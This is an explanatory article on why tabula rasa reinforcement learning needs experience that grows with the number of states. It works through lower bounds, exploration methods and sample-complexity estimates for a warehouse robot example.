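# Reinforcement learning from nothing: why learning time grows with the number of states, and what generalisation changes

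## The problem: states, actions and learning from nothing

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent or learner, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It tries to find a way of behaving that collects as much reward as possible over time. The environment may be a board game, a chemical plant, a robot's surroundings or a simulation of any of these. Gathering experience usually takes time and money, so a basic question is how much of it a learner needs. The answer depends on what the learner can assume at the start. In the baseline case, it can assume almost nothing.

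Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) explains the set-up with a short made-up run. The agent is in state 65 and has four actions. It picks action 2, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. A step later it is back in state 65 and picks action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state can turn out differently, so the agent has to learn what happens on average. It also isn't told what action 3 would have brought, or which action was right. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, every training example comes with the right answer.

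### States, values and the Bellman equation

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. If a robot's battery level affects whether it gets home, the battery level belongs in the state. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a problem with such states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for what follows each action. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

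*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, has an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low, it can also go and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can. If its battery runs flat during a search, someone rescues and recharges it, and the reward is −3.

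The chapter leaves the probabilities as letters, so here are some numbers. A successful search brings 2 cans on average and waiting brings 1. A search on a high battery leaves it high 70% of the time and low otherwise. A search on a low battery runs it flat 40% of the time. For a robot with a low battery, the best total it can expect after each choice is then:

| Steps left | Search | Wait | Recharge |
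|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 3 | 3.7 |

Recharging earns no immediate reward, but with three steps left it is still the best choice because it gives the robot a high battery with two steps to go. That position is worth 3.7, because searching earns 2 immediately and then leads to a position worth 2 (70% chance) or 1 (30% chance).

The numbers in the table are values of Q*, the optimal value function. Q* gives the total future reward a learner can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts optimally afterwards. The calculation just made is an instance of the Bellman equation, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out in general form. For step h it reads

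Q*ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q*ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. After the last step Q* is zero, so anyone who has the rewards and probabilities can start at the end and work backwards without ever switching the robot on.

Three more terms complete the picture. An episode is one run from start to finish, after which the world resets. The horizon H is the number of steps in it. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the optimal policy simply takes the action with the highest Q*. As the can-collecting robot shows, the best action can change with the number of steps left, so in general Q* consists of S × A × H separate numbers. (Part of the literature lets the run go on forever and shrinks future rewards by a factor γ per step. There 1/(1−γ) does the work of the horizon,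 so γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps.)

The learner is given neither the rewards nor the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes an agent that starts with only a list of six states and a list of four actions. The agent does not know how the states are arranged, what the actions do or where rewards come from.

### Measuring how long learning takes

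Many algorithms are proven to reach optimal behaviour eventually. Kaelbling and colleagues called this guarantee reassuring but useless in practice, because an agent that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum is often preferable to one that reaches the optimum very slowly. Two other measures are more informative.

Sample complexity is the number of episodes or steps a learner needs before it acts within a set error ε of optimal, with at most a probability δ of failure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results of this form. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

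Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Suppose the best policy earns 80 per episode and the learner's first three episodes earn 20, 50 and 79. Its regret so far is 60 + 30 + 1 = 91. With ε set at 5, the first two episodes each count once as not good enough, however bad they were.

Researchers disagree about which of the two to use. Kaelbling and colleagues preferred regret because it penalises a mistake whenever it happens, and they thought that ignoring mistakes made during a learning period was usually wrong for an agent with a long working life. Steier prefers PAC guarantees where data are scarce or mistakes are serious, and gives clinical trials as an example. That example also seems to support regret, since the patients treated during the learning period count too. A reasonable rule is to choose according to where the learning takes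 place. In a simulator, failed episodes use only computing time, so sample complexity is the natural measure. On a shop floor, failures during learning have real consequences, so regret is more suitable. The choice also matters less than it used to, because Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill showed, as Steier describes, that an algorithm with a guarantee for every ε at once automatically has a bound on its regret.

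### Access to the world

How much a learner can find out per step depends on how it gets its data. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) distinguish three ways to get it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner chooses an action, observes the next state and the reward, and continues from that state. To find out what happens in a distant state, it has to reach that state through its own actions, and it may not know which actions lead there.

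A generative model is a simulator that returns the outcome of any action in any state on request, so the learner doesn't have to travel to a state to try an action there. It is as if someone could set the robot down anywhere in the building. Chi and colleagues point out that this setting is worth studying even where no such simulator exists, because it gives a benchmark for what any learner could achieve.

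When the transitions are known, the learner has the whole transition function and only has to discover the reward. Having a simulator is different, though the two are easily confused. Bista (2026) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that a simulator's step function supplies only samples, and working backwards through the Bellman equation requires the transition probabilities.

If the rewards are known as well, no statistical learning is left to do, though the problem may still be very hard. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives the example of Rubik's cube, since a person can know exactly how the cube works and still be unable to solve it. The difficulty in such a case is a lack of computation, which more experience does not fix.

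### The claim of 2013, and two meanings of "tabula rasa"

Wen and Van Roy observed in *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems* (2013) that most work on provably efficient reinforcement learning algorithms concerned tabula rasa ("blank slate") learning, in which the algorithm starts with little or no knowledge of transition probabilities and rewards. The learning time of such algorithms grows at least linearly with the number of states. Wen and Van Roy concluded that this limited their practical use, because "state spaces in most contexts of practical interest are enormous".

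"At least linearly" means that doubling the number of states at least doubles the learning time, and may increase it far more. Such a learner has to try every state because nothing it observes in one state bears on any other. Wen and Van Roy proposed generalisation as a solution. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, the longer version of their paper, defines this as changing a value estimate for one situation because of observations made in others.

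*Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) starts from the fact that, on some MDPs with n states, the expected regret after T steps is at least of order √(nT). The average loss per step is then at least of order √(n/T), which drops below a fixed ε only when T is larger than about n/ε². The time needed is again proportional to the number of states. Both this bound and the 2013 claim concern the worst case for a learner with no prior knowledge, and learning can be faster in particular MDPs.

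The phrase "tabula rasa" can mislead, because people who build game-playing programs use it to mean learning without human expertise, with no recorded games and no hand-written advice about good positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies it to AlphaZero, which started from random play and knew only the rules of the games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, still uses it that way. Such a program still has the rules, which specify exactly what every move does, and it may use a neural network, whose shared parameters carry what it learns from one position over to others.

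*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in much the same sense, for training without previously learned policies or stored data. A neural network that learns an Atari game from random initial settings is a tabula rasa learner by this definition, but at best a doubtful case by Wen and Van Roy's standard, because it generalises from one screen to the next.

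AlphaZero does not refute the theorems, because they concern learners for which experience in one state gives no information about another. Confusing the two meanings of "tabula rasa" would make it seem to, so from here on the term refers only to such learners, and "without human data" describes the game-playing programs.

The clearest example of the strict kind is a tabular method, which keeps a separate entry for each state and action. Bista explains that each update changes only one entry, so the method treats two nearly identical states as unrelated, and that the entries for a state the learner has never visited keep their initial values.

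### How states multiply

This matters mainly because state spaces can be large. A state is a combination of variables, so d variables that each take m values give m^d states. Bista's small example is a grid of 16 cells with four actions, for which the table has 64 entries. His larger one is a robot described by two position coordinates, two velocities, a battery level and the distance to an obstacle. If each of these six variables takes only 20 values and the robot has five actions, the table has 20⁶ × 5 = 320 million entries. With ten such variables, it has about 51 trillion.

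Coarser measurements make the table smaller, but they discard detail that may matter. With camera images, the table becomes absurdly large. An 84-by-84 image has 7,056 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 2,000 digits. Only a tiny share of those images would occur in practice, but a learner that starts from nothing cannot predict which ones.

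A warehouse robot will serve as the running example. It moves on a floor of 100 by 100 squares, so it has 10,000 possible positions. Its battery has 10 levels. There are 10 shelves, each full or empty, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The number of states is therefore

S = 10,000 × 10 × 1,024 = 102.4 million.

The robot has A = 4 actions, one for each direction, and it serves a shelf by driving up to it. An episode starts from a random state and lasts H = 100 steps. The reward for each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is at most 100. A table with one entry per state and action has 409.6 million entries. If the best action may also depend on the number of steps left, as it did for the can collector, the table needs about 41 billion entries.

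This machine is simple enough for any engineer to describe with a floor plan and a dozen variables. But an eleventh shelf would double the number of states, and a second robot with its own position and battery would multiply it by 100,000, to about ten trillion.

Suppose there is a wall next to one of the squares. A person would learn this by bumping into it once, but a tabular learner has to discover it 10,240 times, once for every combination of battery level and shelves, because each combination is a different state.

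### What to find out about a learning problem

Steier offers a rough template for how much experience a problem demands:

episodes ≈ coverage × structure × (a power of H) × 1/ε² × log(1/δ)

He says this is a way of reading many separate results, not a theorem. Coverage stands for how well the available data cover the behaviour to be learned, and it counts as 1 when the learner explores for itself. Structure stands for the number of things to learn, which is S × A for a tabula rasa learner. The remaining factors depend on what the user asks for. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of episodes, but cutting the permitted chance of failure δ from 5% to 0.05% only multiplies it by about two and a half.

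For someone who has to judge a learning problem, this suggests an order of work:

1. Count S, A and H, settle what kind of access the learner has, and work out what it would cost to learn every state separately. If that is affordable, there is no need to go on.
2. Look at how the learner explores. Some popular methods can turn a cost proportional to S into one that grows exponentially with it.
3. Ask what the learner may assume about the world, so that one state tells it something about others. In the warehouse, for instance, walls stay where they are whatever the shelves hold.
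4. Check whether that assumption is true, or near enough, and whether it is strong enough to help once outcomes are random and computing time counts as well.
5. Compare the estimate with what trained agents have actually needed on large problems.
6. Consider starting from a pretrained model. The thing to find out then is whether the model already produces the desired behaviour some of the time, since a learner can only reinforce what it tries.

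## Working out the cost when every state must be learned separately

Suppose a world has 1,000 states, and in each state one of four actions is right, decided by a separate roll of a fair four-sided die. The learner knows this but not the results of the rolls, and it finds out whether an action is right as soon as it tries it.

Whatever order the learner tries the actions in, the right one is equally likely to come first, second, third or last. In the first three cases, the learner needs one, two or three tries. In the last case, three tries are also enough, because the learner has ruled out every other action. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 tries per state, or 2,250 for all 1,000 states.

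Nothing the learner finds out in one state helps it learn the next one faster. At the start there are 4^1,000 possible worlds, all equally likely. Once the learner has found the right action in 999 states, four worlds remain, still equally likely, so it knows no more about the last state than it did at the start. With 2,000 states it would need 4,500 tries on average. If it knew that the same action was right in every state, it would need an average of only 2.25 tries, however many states there were.

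Tolerating mistakes doesn't change this much. A learner that may be wrong in 5% of the states can guess in about 67 of the 1,000 instead of learning them, since a quarter of its guesses will be right. The remaining work is still proportional to the number of states.

For the warehouse robot, with its 102.4 million states, the same calculation gives 230 million tries, or 2.3 million episodes of 100 steps each. This estimate is far too low, because it assumes that the robot is told immediately whether an action was right and never takes a step in a state where it already knows the right action.

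### What noise adds

Now suppose that the right action succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε and the others with probability 1/2, and that each success gives a reward of 1. Choosing a wrong action then lowers the expected reward by ε. After n tries of each action, the right one is ahead by about εn successes, but chance alone moves the number of successes by about √n/2. With ε = 0.1, both are 2.5 after 25 tries, so the lead is hard to distinguish from chance. After 400 tries, the lead is 40 and the typical fluctuation is 10. The number of tries needed grows as 1/ε², which explains the 1/ε² in Steier's template.

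A more exact version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for telling two probability distributions apart. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses a bound for success rates of 1/2 and 1/2 + ε: the divergence is at most 4ε² when ε is no more than 1/4. To keep the chance of error below δ, a learner needs roughly log(1/δ) units of evidence. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, it needs about 3 units and gets at most 0.04 per try, so it needs at least about 75 tries.

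A problem with a single state and several actions of unknown payoff is called a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines, and each action is an arm. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, also consider a version with many states, where each episode puts the learner in a random state for a single action. They assume no similarity between the states, so each one is a separate bandit. To find the best action everywhere, the learner needs about

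(1/probability of the state) × (sum of 1/gap² over the wrong actions)

episodes for whichever state makes this largest, where the gap is how much worse an action is than the best one. If the 1,000 states are equally likely and every gap is 0.1, the cost is about 1,000 × 3 × 100 = 300,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Without noise it was 2,250.

### Independence as a belief

The same argument has a Bayesian form, in which the learner starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds, the prior, and updates it with each observation. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, assume in their regret analysis that the world comes from a prior that treats every combination of state, action and step separately. For the transitions from each combination, the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a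 set of imaginary past observations. A learner that takes this prior as its starting belief estimates the probability of moving to state s′ as

(imaginary visits to s′ + observed visits to s′) / (all imaginary visits + all observed visits)

where every count refers to that one combination of state, action and step. A million observations elsewhere leave the estimate exactly where it was.

*Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) describes this independence as a strong assumption and attributes its popularity to the simple update, in which the learner adds one to a counter after each transition. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) says that when nothing is known in advance, a common choice is to start with one imaginary visit to every possible next state.

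In a large world, that choice is a strong assumption. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps trying one action in one state and always lands in the same next state. After n tries, it gives that outcome a probability of (1 + n)/(102.4 million + n). This probability reaches one half only after about 102.4 million tries for a single entry in the table. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) describes this problem and proposes a prior under which each action is likely to have only a few possible outcomes.

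The learner here treats states as independent, but the world may be much more regular. *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares independent Dirichlet priors with a prior that lets data from one state inform estimates for nearby states. Given the same observed transitions, the second gave clearly better estimates of how the test world worked. The lower bounds below therefore apply to a learner that cannot rule out an irregular world, even if its world is regular.

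### A world built to be hard

Finding worlds in which every algorithm is slow is enough to prove that no algorithm can do better. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues built a family of such worlds. One about the size of the warehouse has 89.5 million states and four actions.

Every episode begins in a waiting state, where the learner can stay for up to about a third of the episode or leave sooner. Leaving takes it to the root of a tree, where each action always leads to a different branch. With four actions and 14 levels, the tree has 67 million leaves, and the learner can choose which one to reach.

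At a leaf, every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, and the learner stays there until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives none. Rewards start only after the latest possible arrival, so the learner loses nothing by waiting.

The one exception is a particular action at a particular leaf and step, which reaches the good state slightly more than half the time. The learner has to find this combination. A complete map of the tree would not help, since the map is the same whichever combination is the exception.

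Each episode tests one combination of leaf, action and step, so the world behaves like a bandit with one arm per combination. Most of the states in a tree are leaves, and the number of possible arrival times is about a third of H, so the number of arms is proportional to H × S × A. The warehouse-sized example has 67 million leaves, 4 actions and 33 arrival times, or 8.9 billion arms. The factor H comes from the waiting state, because without it the learner would always reach the leaves at the same step.

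The special arm must be good enough that missing it matters. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues make it worth 2ε more per episode than the others. Because the good state pays over a large part of the episode, this takes only a small rise in probability, of order ε/H. Detecting a rise of that size takes about (H/ε)² pulls, and with HSA arms to check the total is

HSA × (H/ε)² = SAH³/ε².

To show that even a clever learner can't skip most of the arms, the proof compares worlds, a method known as a change of distribution. In the reference world, no arm is special. In another world, arm 17 is special and everything else is the same, so only pulls of arm 17 give the learner evidence about which of the two worlds it is in. The total evidence is exactly the expected number of those pulls times the divergence for one pull.

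A reliable learner must nevertheless reach different conclusions in the two worlds. If arm 17 is special, a policy that pulls it no more than half the time loses at least ε, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must recommend a policy that pulls it more than half the time. It cannot recommend this for every arm in the reference world, because a policy can pull only one arm more than half the time. For nearly every arm, then, the learner must change its recommendation when that arm is special, and doing so reliably takes evidence of order log(1/δ). It must therefore pull each of these arms about (H/ε)² × log(1/δ) times, even in the reference world. Each episode contains one pull, so the number of episodes needed is the sum of these pulls over the arms.

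Every policy is optimal in the reference world, but the learner still has to search for a long time there. It must also be reliable in the other worlds, so it cannot stop until it has checked that it is not in one of them.

### The bounds

The theorem of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues is that, in the worst case, a learner needs on average at least

(1/3456) × (SAH³/ε²) × log(1/δ)

episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal. It requires ε ≤ H/24 and δ ≤ 1/16. The same worlds give a bound on regret: over T episodes, with T at least HSA, any algorithm loses at least a constant times √(H³SAT) in the worst of them. Known algorithms attain both bounds up to constants and logarithms.

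The tree also has to fit into the episode, since a learner that starts in one place can reach only a limited number of states in H steps. If H is too short, A^(H/3−2) replaces S in the bound. With four actions and 20 steps, that is about 650 states, however large the world is. With 100 steps, this limit doesn't affect the bound for the warehouse.

When the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode, the waiting state is no longer useful. One factor of H disappears, leaving SAH²/ε² × log(1/δ) episodes and a regret of √(H²SAT). Dann and Brunskill had already proved the result for the number of episodes in 2015, according to *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

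An older result, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), covers a learner that never restarts. The paper uses the diameter D to measure how hard it is to get from state to state. Each pair of states has an average number of steps that the best policy needs to get from one to the other, and D is the largest of these averages. The paper proves that any algorithm has a regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT) in some world, once T is at least DSA.

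Their hard world consists of S/2 copies of a two-state world in which only one state gives a reward. Only one copy has an action that is slightly more likely than the others to lead to the rewarding state, so the learner again faces a bandit problem with a number of arms proportional to SA. T counts steps in this bound and episodes in the newer one. If each episode has H steps and D is about as large as H, √(DSAT) becomes √(H²SAT) when T is counted in episodes, so the two results agree.

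### The estimate for the warehouse

The robot has S = 102.4 million, A = 4 and H = 100. Suppose its owner accepts a loss of ε = 10 out of a possible 100 per episode. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is

102.4 million × 4 × 100³ / 10² ≈ 4 × 10¹² episodes.

The regret bound gives the same figure, since the average loss per episode, √(H³SA/T), falls to 10 when T is about 4 × 10¹².

Dropping the constants matters here, and ε = 10 is also outside the theorem's condition, which allows at most 4.2. The proof uses that condition only to simplify one inequality, so it still works for the tree with 8.9 billion arms if we use the exact divergence instead. With δ = 5%, each arm needs at least 5.5 pulls on average, for a total of about 48 billion episodes. This is a strict minimum for the worst world of about this size, while 4 × 10¹² shows how the number of episodes scales. At one step per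 second, 48 billion episodes would take about 150,000 years, and 4 × 10¹² would take about 13 million.

Storage is a much smaller problem. The table of 41 billion entries would take about 160 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits on an ordinary disk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that large tables are a problem for learning as well as for memory.

The floor plan doesn't change during an episode. If the robot may therefore assume that its actions have the same effects at step 5 as at step 95, the bound without constants drops by a factor of 100 to SAH²/ε², or about 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes. This is a small form of generalisation, because the robot can use what it sees at one step to learn about the others, but it still has to learn every state separately.

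### When the real cost is lower

A real world may be much easier to learn than the worst one of its size. The first thing to check is whether all the states can occur, because S should count only those the learner can meet. If warehouse deliveries follow a routine that produces only 20 of the 1,024 shelf combinations, the robot faces 2 million states and the estimate falls from 4 × 10¹² to 8 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

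States that are merely hard to reach also matter less. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) calls a state "significant" if some policy can reach it with at least a chosen probability. If no policy reaches a state at a given step more than once in a million episodes, the robot loses at most 0.0001 per episode on average from mistakes there. The loss from one such state is negligible against ε = 10, but the combined loss from a hundred million of them may not be, so Jin and colleagues set the threshold low enough to keep the combined loss small.

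Wagenmaker and colleagues work out how the number of episodes needed to learn about a state depends on how easily the learner can reach it. Suppose a learner can reach some state in at most 1% of episodes. Each visit takes 100 episodes on average, but a mistake there does only a hundredth of the damage. The learner can accept an error 100 times larger, so it needs only one ten-thousandth as many visits. Learning about this state therefore takes a hundredth as many episodes as learning about an easily reached one.

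An algorithm may not benefit from any of this. Jaksch and colleagues admit that their algorithm, UCRL2, cannot handle states that no policy can reach. It always allows for a tiny chance of reaching such a state and receiving the highest possible reward there, so it keeps basing its plans on a state it will never reach.

Differences between actions matter too. A robot that loses 50 units of reward by turning left finds this out sooner than one that loses 2. Wagenmaker and colleagues combine gaps and reachability in one measure of how hard a particular world is. When every state has a single best action and the learner wants the exact optimum, the measure is

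Σₕ min over π of max over (s, a) of 1 / (w × gap²)

where w is the probability that exploration policy π visits state s and takes action a at step h. The learner needs about 1/gap² visits to reject an action, and dividing by w turns visits into episodes. Since ε does not appear, a demand for more precision eventually stops raising the cost. The general version of the measure, which allows an error of ε, never exceeds H³SA/ε².

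Even this measure still depends on S. At each step, the probabilities of visiting each state-action pair add up to 1, so some pair has a probability of at most 1/(SA). If the gaps stay the same size as the number of states grows, the learning time needed to find the exact optimum in every state grows at least in proportion to S.

The measure also matters when choosing between regret and sample complexity. In one example from Wagenmaker and colleagues, the best first action rarely leads to a certain state, while a worse action always does. If the best action leads there 1% of the time, a learner that tries to keep its regret low visits that state about once in 100 episodes. A learner judged only on its final policy can go there every time and learn the right action about 100 times faster. An owner who trains the robot in a simulator can use this faster approach.

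Favourable structure in the environment can help even more. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an environment where one trajectory earns more reward than any other and a few episodes should be enough to identify it.

Such results are hard to use for advance estimates because they depend on gaps and visiting probabilities that nobody knows before learning. The theory is also incomplete. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) claims the first lower bound specific to each world in the episodic PAC setting, but the bound covers only deterministic worlds. A year later, *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* reported that the other lower bounds of this kind applied only to finding an exact and unique optimum.

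*Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) compares the measure of Wagenmaker and colleagues with a newer one based on whole policies, and each is lower than the other in some worlds. Someone who knows nothing about the gaps can safely use the worst-case formula with a realistic S, though the result may be far too high.

### Learning the world for any reward

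Sometimes the owner doesn't yet know the robot's task, or expects to adjust the reward several times. The robot could then explore first, without any reward, and later work out a policy for whatever reward the owner chooses. Jin and colleagues proved that a learner that must be ready for any reward function needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. When transitions do not depend on the step, this is S times as many episodes as a single known reward requires.

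The extra factor is the number of states an action can lead to. With a known reward, the learner only needs the average value of the next state, which is one number per action. If the reward may change, the learner needs the probability of each next state, because a later reward could depend on any of them.

The hard case in Jin and colleagues' proof starts with one state from which every action leads to one of 2n final states, all almost equally likely. A tester can expose small errors in any part of the learned distribution by choosing rewards for the final states, so the learner needs about nA/ε² episodes for this one starting state. They then place n such states at the bottom of a tree. The tester can offer a large reward for visiting any one of them, so the learner must learn the distributions at all n. The total is about n²A/ε² episodes, and longer episodes multiply this by H².

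For the warehouse, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ episodes. This is very pessimistic for a robot that always moves to a nearby position, but a tabula rasa learner cannot assume this, and the bound allows for worlds in which any action might lead to any state.

The agent can then explore once and use the data for any number of rewards. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, plus smaller terms, which matches the lower bound in S, A and ε. For only a handful of tasks, learning each one separately takes fewer episodes by the worst-case figures.

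### Planning from one state with a simulator

The methods so far learn a policy for every state, but a robot deciding what to do next only needs an action for the state it is in. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) showed that, with a generative model, the number of samples needed to choose that action need not depend on S.

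Their algorithm uses the simulator to draw C random outcomes of each action in the current state. It does the same in each resulting state, and repeats this until it has built a tree H steps deep. Then it works backwards through the tree as in the Bellman equation, averaging over the samples for each action and picking the best action at each state. The robot takes the best first action, and the algorithm starts again from the robot's new state.

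The choice of action depends only on the average value of the possible next states. A small sample gives a good estimate of that average even when there are millions of possible next states, although it gives a poor picture of where the action leads. C can therefore stay the same however many states there are.

Looking H steps ahead, with A actions and C samples of each, requires a tree with (A × C)^H branches at the bottom. With 4 actions and 10 samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes 40⁵ = 102.4 million branches, the same as the number of states in the warehouse. Looking ahead over the whole episode would take about 10¹⁶⁰.

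Ten samples are also far fewer than the proof requires. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 1, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues require looking 79 steps ahead and taking more than 50 billion samples per action at every point in the tree. Kearns and colleagues suggest some savings, such as sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root.

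No planner can avoid the exponential growth in general. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a world shaped like a binary tree of depth H, where one random leaf holds all the reward. The simulator only reveals what happens at the states the planner queries, so the planner needs on the order of 2^H calls to find that leaf. Merging branches that reach the same state at the same depth can keep the search smaller, because the tree then never grows wider than the number of reachable states. But the number of calls is then roughly that width times H, so it depends on the number of states again.

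## Choosing how to explore

A learner that starts with no knowledge of its world needs an amount of experience at least proportional to the number of states. A good explorer can come close to that minimum, while a poor one may need exponentially more experience in the same world.

### Random wandering on a chain

Wen and Van Roy show the difference on a chain of N states. Each episode starts at the left end and lasts N steps. At each step, the learner chooses to move one state left or right. Only the state at the right end gives a reward, and the learner gets there in time only if it moves right N − 1 times in a row.

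The most widely used exploration method is ε-greedy. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε it takes a random one. Here ε is the exploration rate, not the permitted error. In Boltzmann exploration, the learner picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimated value/η), and a higher "temperature" η makes its choices more random.

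Suppose either kind of learner starts with estimates of zero. It earns no reward until it reaches the far end, so its estimates stay at zero, the actions stay tied and it chooses between them at random. Its chance of moving right N − 1 times in a row is 1 in 2^(N−1). With 20 states, it needs 524,288 episodes on average to find the reward.

An optimistic learner starts with high estimates instead. An action keeps its high estimate until the learner has found out what it leads to, so the learner keeps trying new things. In a world without chance, every episode either earns the optimum or gives the learner the exact value of at least one more table entry. This is because, after the last step at which the learner used an entry it did not know exactly, it knows the value of everything that followed and can calculate that entry too. The table has S × A × H entries, so a chain of 20 states allows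 at most 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 suboptimal episodes.

With eight states, both figures are 128, but with 30 they are 1,800 and 537 million. Wen and Van Roy show that the optimistic learner is equivalent to a simple, standard method called Q-learning, which updates one table entry after each step, with a learning rate of 1 and infinite starting values. If nothing in the warehouse happened by chance, the limit for the robot would be 41 billion suboptimal episodes.

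Good features don't help a randomly exploring learner find its first reward. Osband and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that every estimate stays at zero until that reward, whatever features the learner uses to generalise. They also give a noisy version of the chain, where a move to the right fails with probability 1/N. With 20 states, even a perfect policy reaches the reward in only 38% of episodes, and a learner that moves at random takes about 1.4 million episodes to find it.

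The warehouse robot would have the same problem if every episode started at a charging station and the only shelf that earned a reward was 60 squares to the east. In 100 random moves, the robot typically ends up about 10 squares from its starting point. It would get 60 squares to the east about once in 5 × 10¹⁷ episodes, far more than the worst-case estimate of 4 × 10¹². But the robot's episodes start from random states, so it sometimes starts next to the shelf and can learn outwards from there. Anyone who can choose where episodes start can avoid much of the difficulty this way.

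A learner that never restarts doesn't have this option. Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, describe an earlier guarantee for ε-greedy exploration in this setting. Under that guarantee, the number of samples grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as many samples. Their own method restores the usual 1/ε² growth, where halving the error takes four times as many, provided that some optimal policy already explores enough.

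### Bonuses for the untried

When outcomes are random, one visit is not enough to determine the value of an action, so the learner has to stay optimistic for longer. Several algorithms do this by counting visits.

E³, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it uses its estimated transition probabilities to plan a route either to high rewards or to an unknown state. R-max, from the same year, stores similar counts but needs only one kind of plan. It assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, then follows the plan that looks best. The learning time of both algorithms grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), Osband,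 Van Roy and colleagues credit Kearns and Singh with recognising that a learner must plan its exploration over several steps to learn in polynomial time.

UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, also stores how often each action led to each next state. It uses these counts to work out a range of plausible transition probabilities, then picks the most favourable world within that range and follows the best policy for it. Over T episodes its regret is at most of order H²S√(AT), so the number of episodes it needs grows as S². This extra factor of S comes from requiring an accurate estimate of every transition probability.

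UCBVI, which Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017, avoids most of that inefficiency. It stores the same counts and works backwards through the Bellman equation with the estimated probabilities, but adds a bonus to each entry, roughly H/√n after n visits. The learner then takes the action with the highest total. The bonus only has to cover the error in the average value of the next state. With enough data, UCBVI's regret matches the lower bound of √(H³SAT), apart from logarithmic factors.

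The "enough data" condition turned out to be hard to meet. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the "burn-in" of different algorithms, which is the experience they need before their guarantees become optimal. The table below applies the formulas to the warehouse with ε = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms. MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) is another algorithm that plans with bonuses, and UCBMQ is a version of Q-learning.

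| Algorithm | Episodes needed | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε | 4 × 10²¹ |
| MVP (2021) | SAH³/ε² + S²AH²/ε | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH³/ε² + SAH⁴/ε | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Modified MVP (2023) | SAH³/ε² | 4 × 10¹² |

The last row gives Zhang and colleagues' result, which matches the lower bound for any number of episodes. The worst-case bound is therefore known up to logarithmic factors when transitions may change from step to step. The learner can act well long before it has enough data to estimate all the transition probabilities. Earlier proofs could not show this, because the estimated probabilities and the estimated values depend on the same data in complicated ways.

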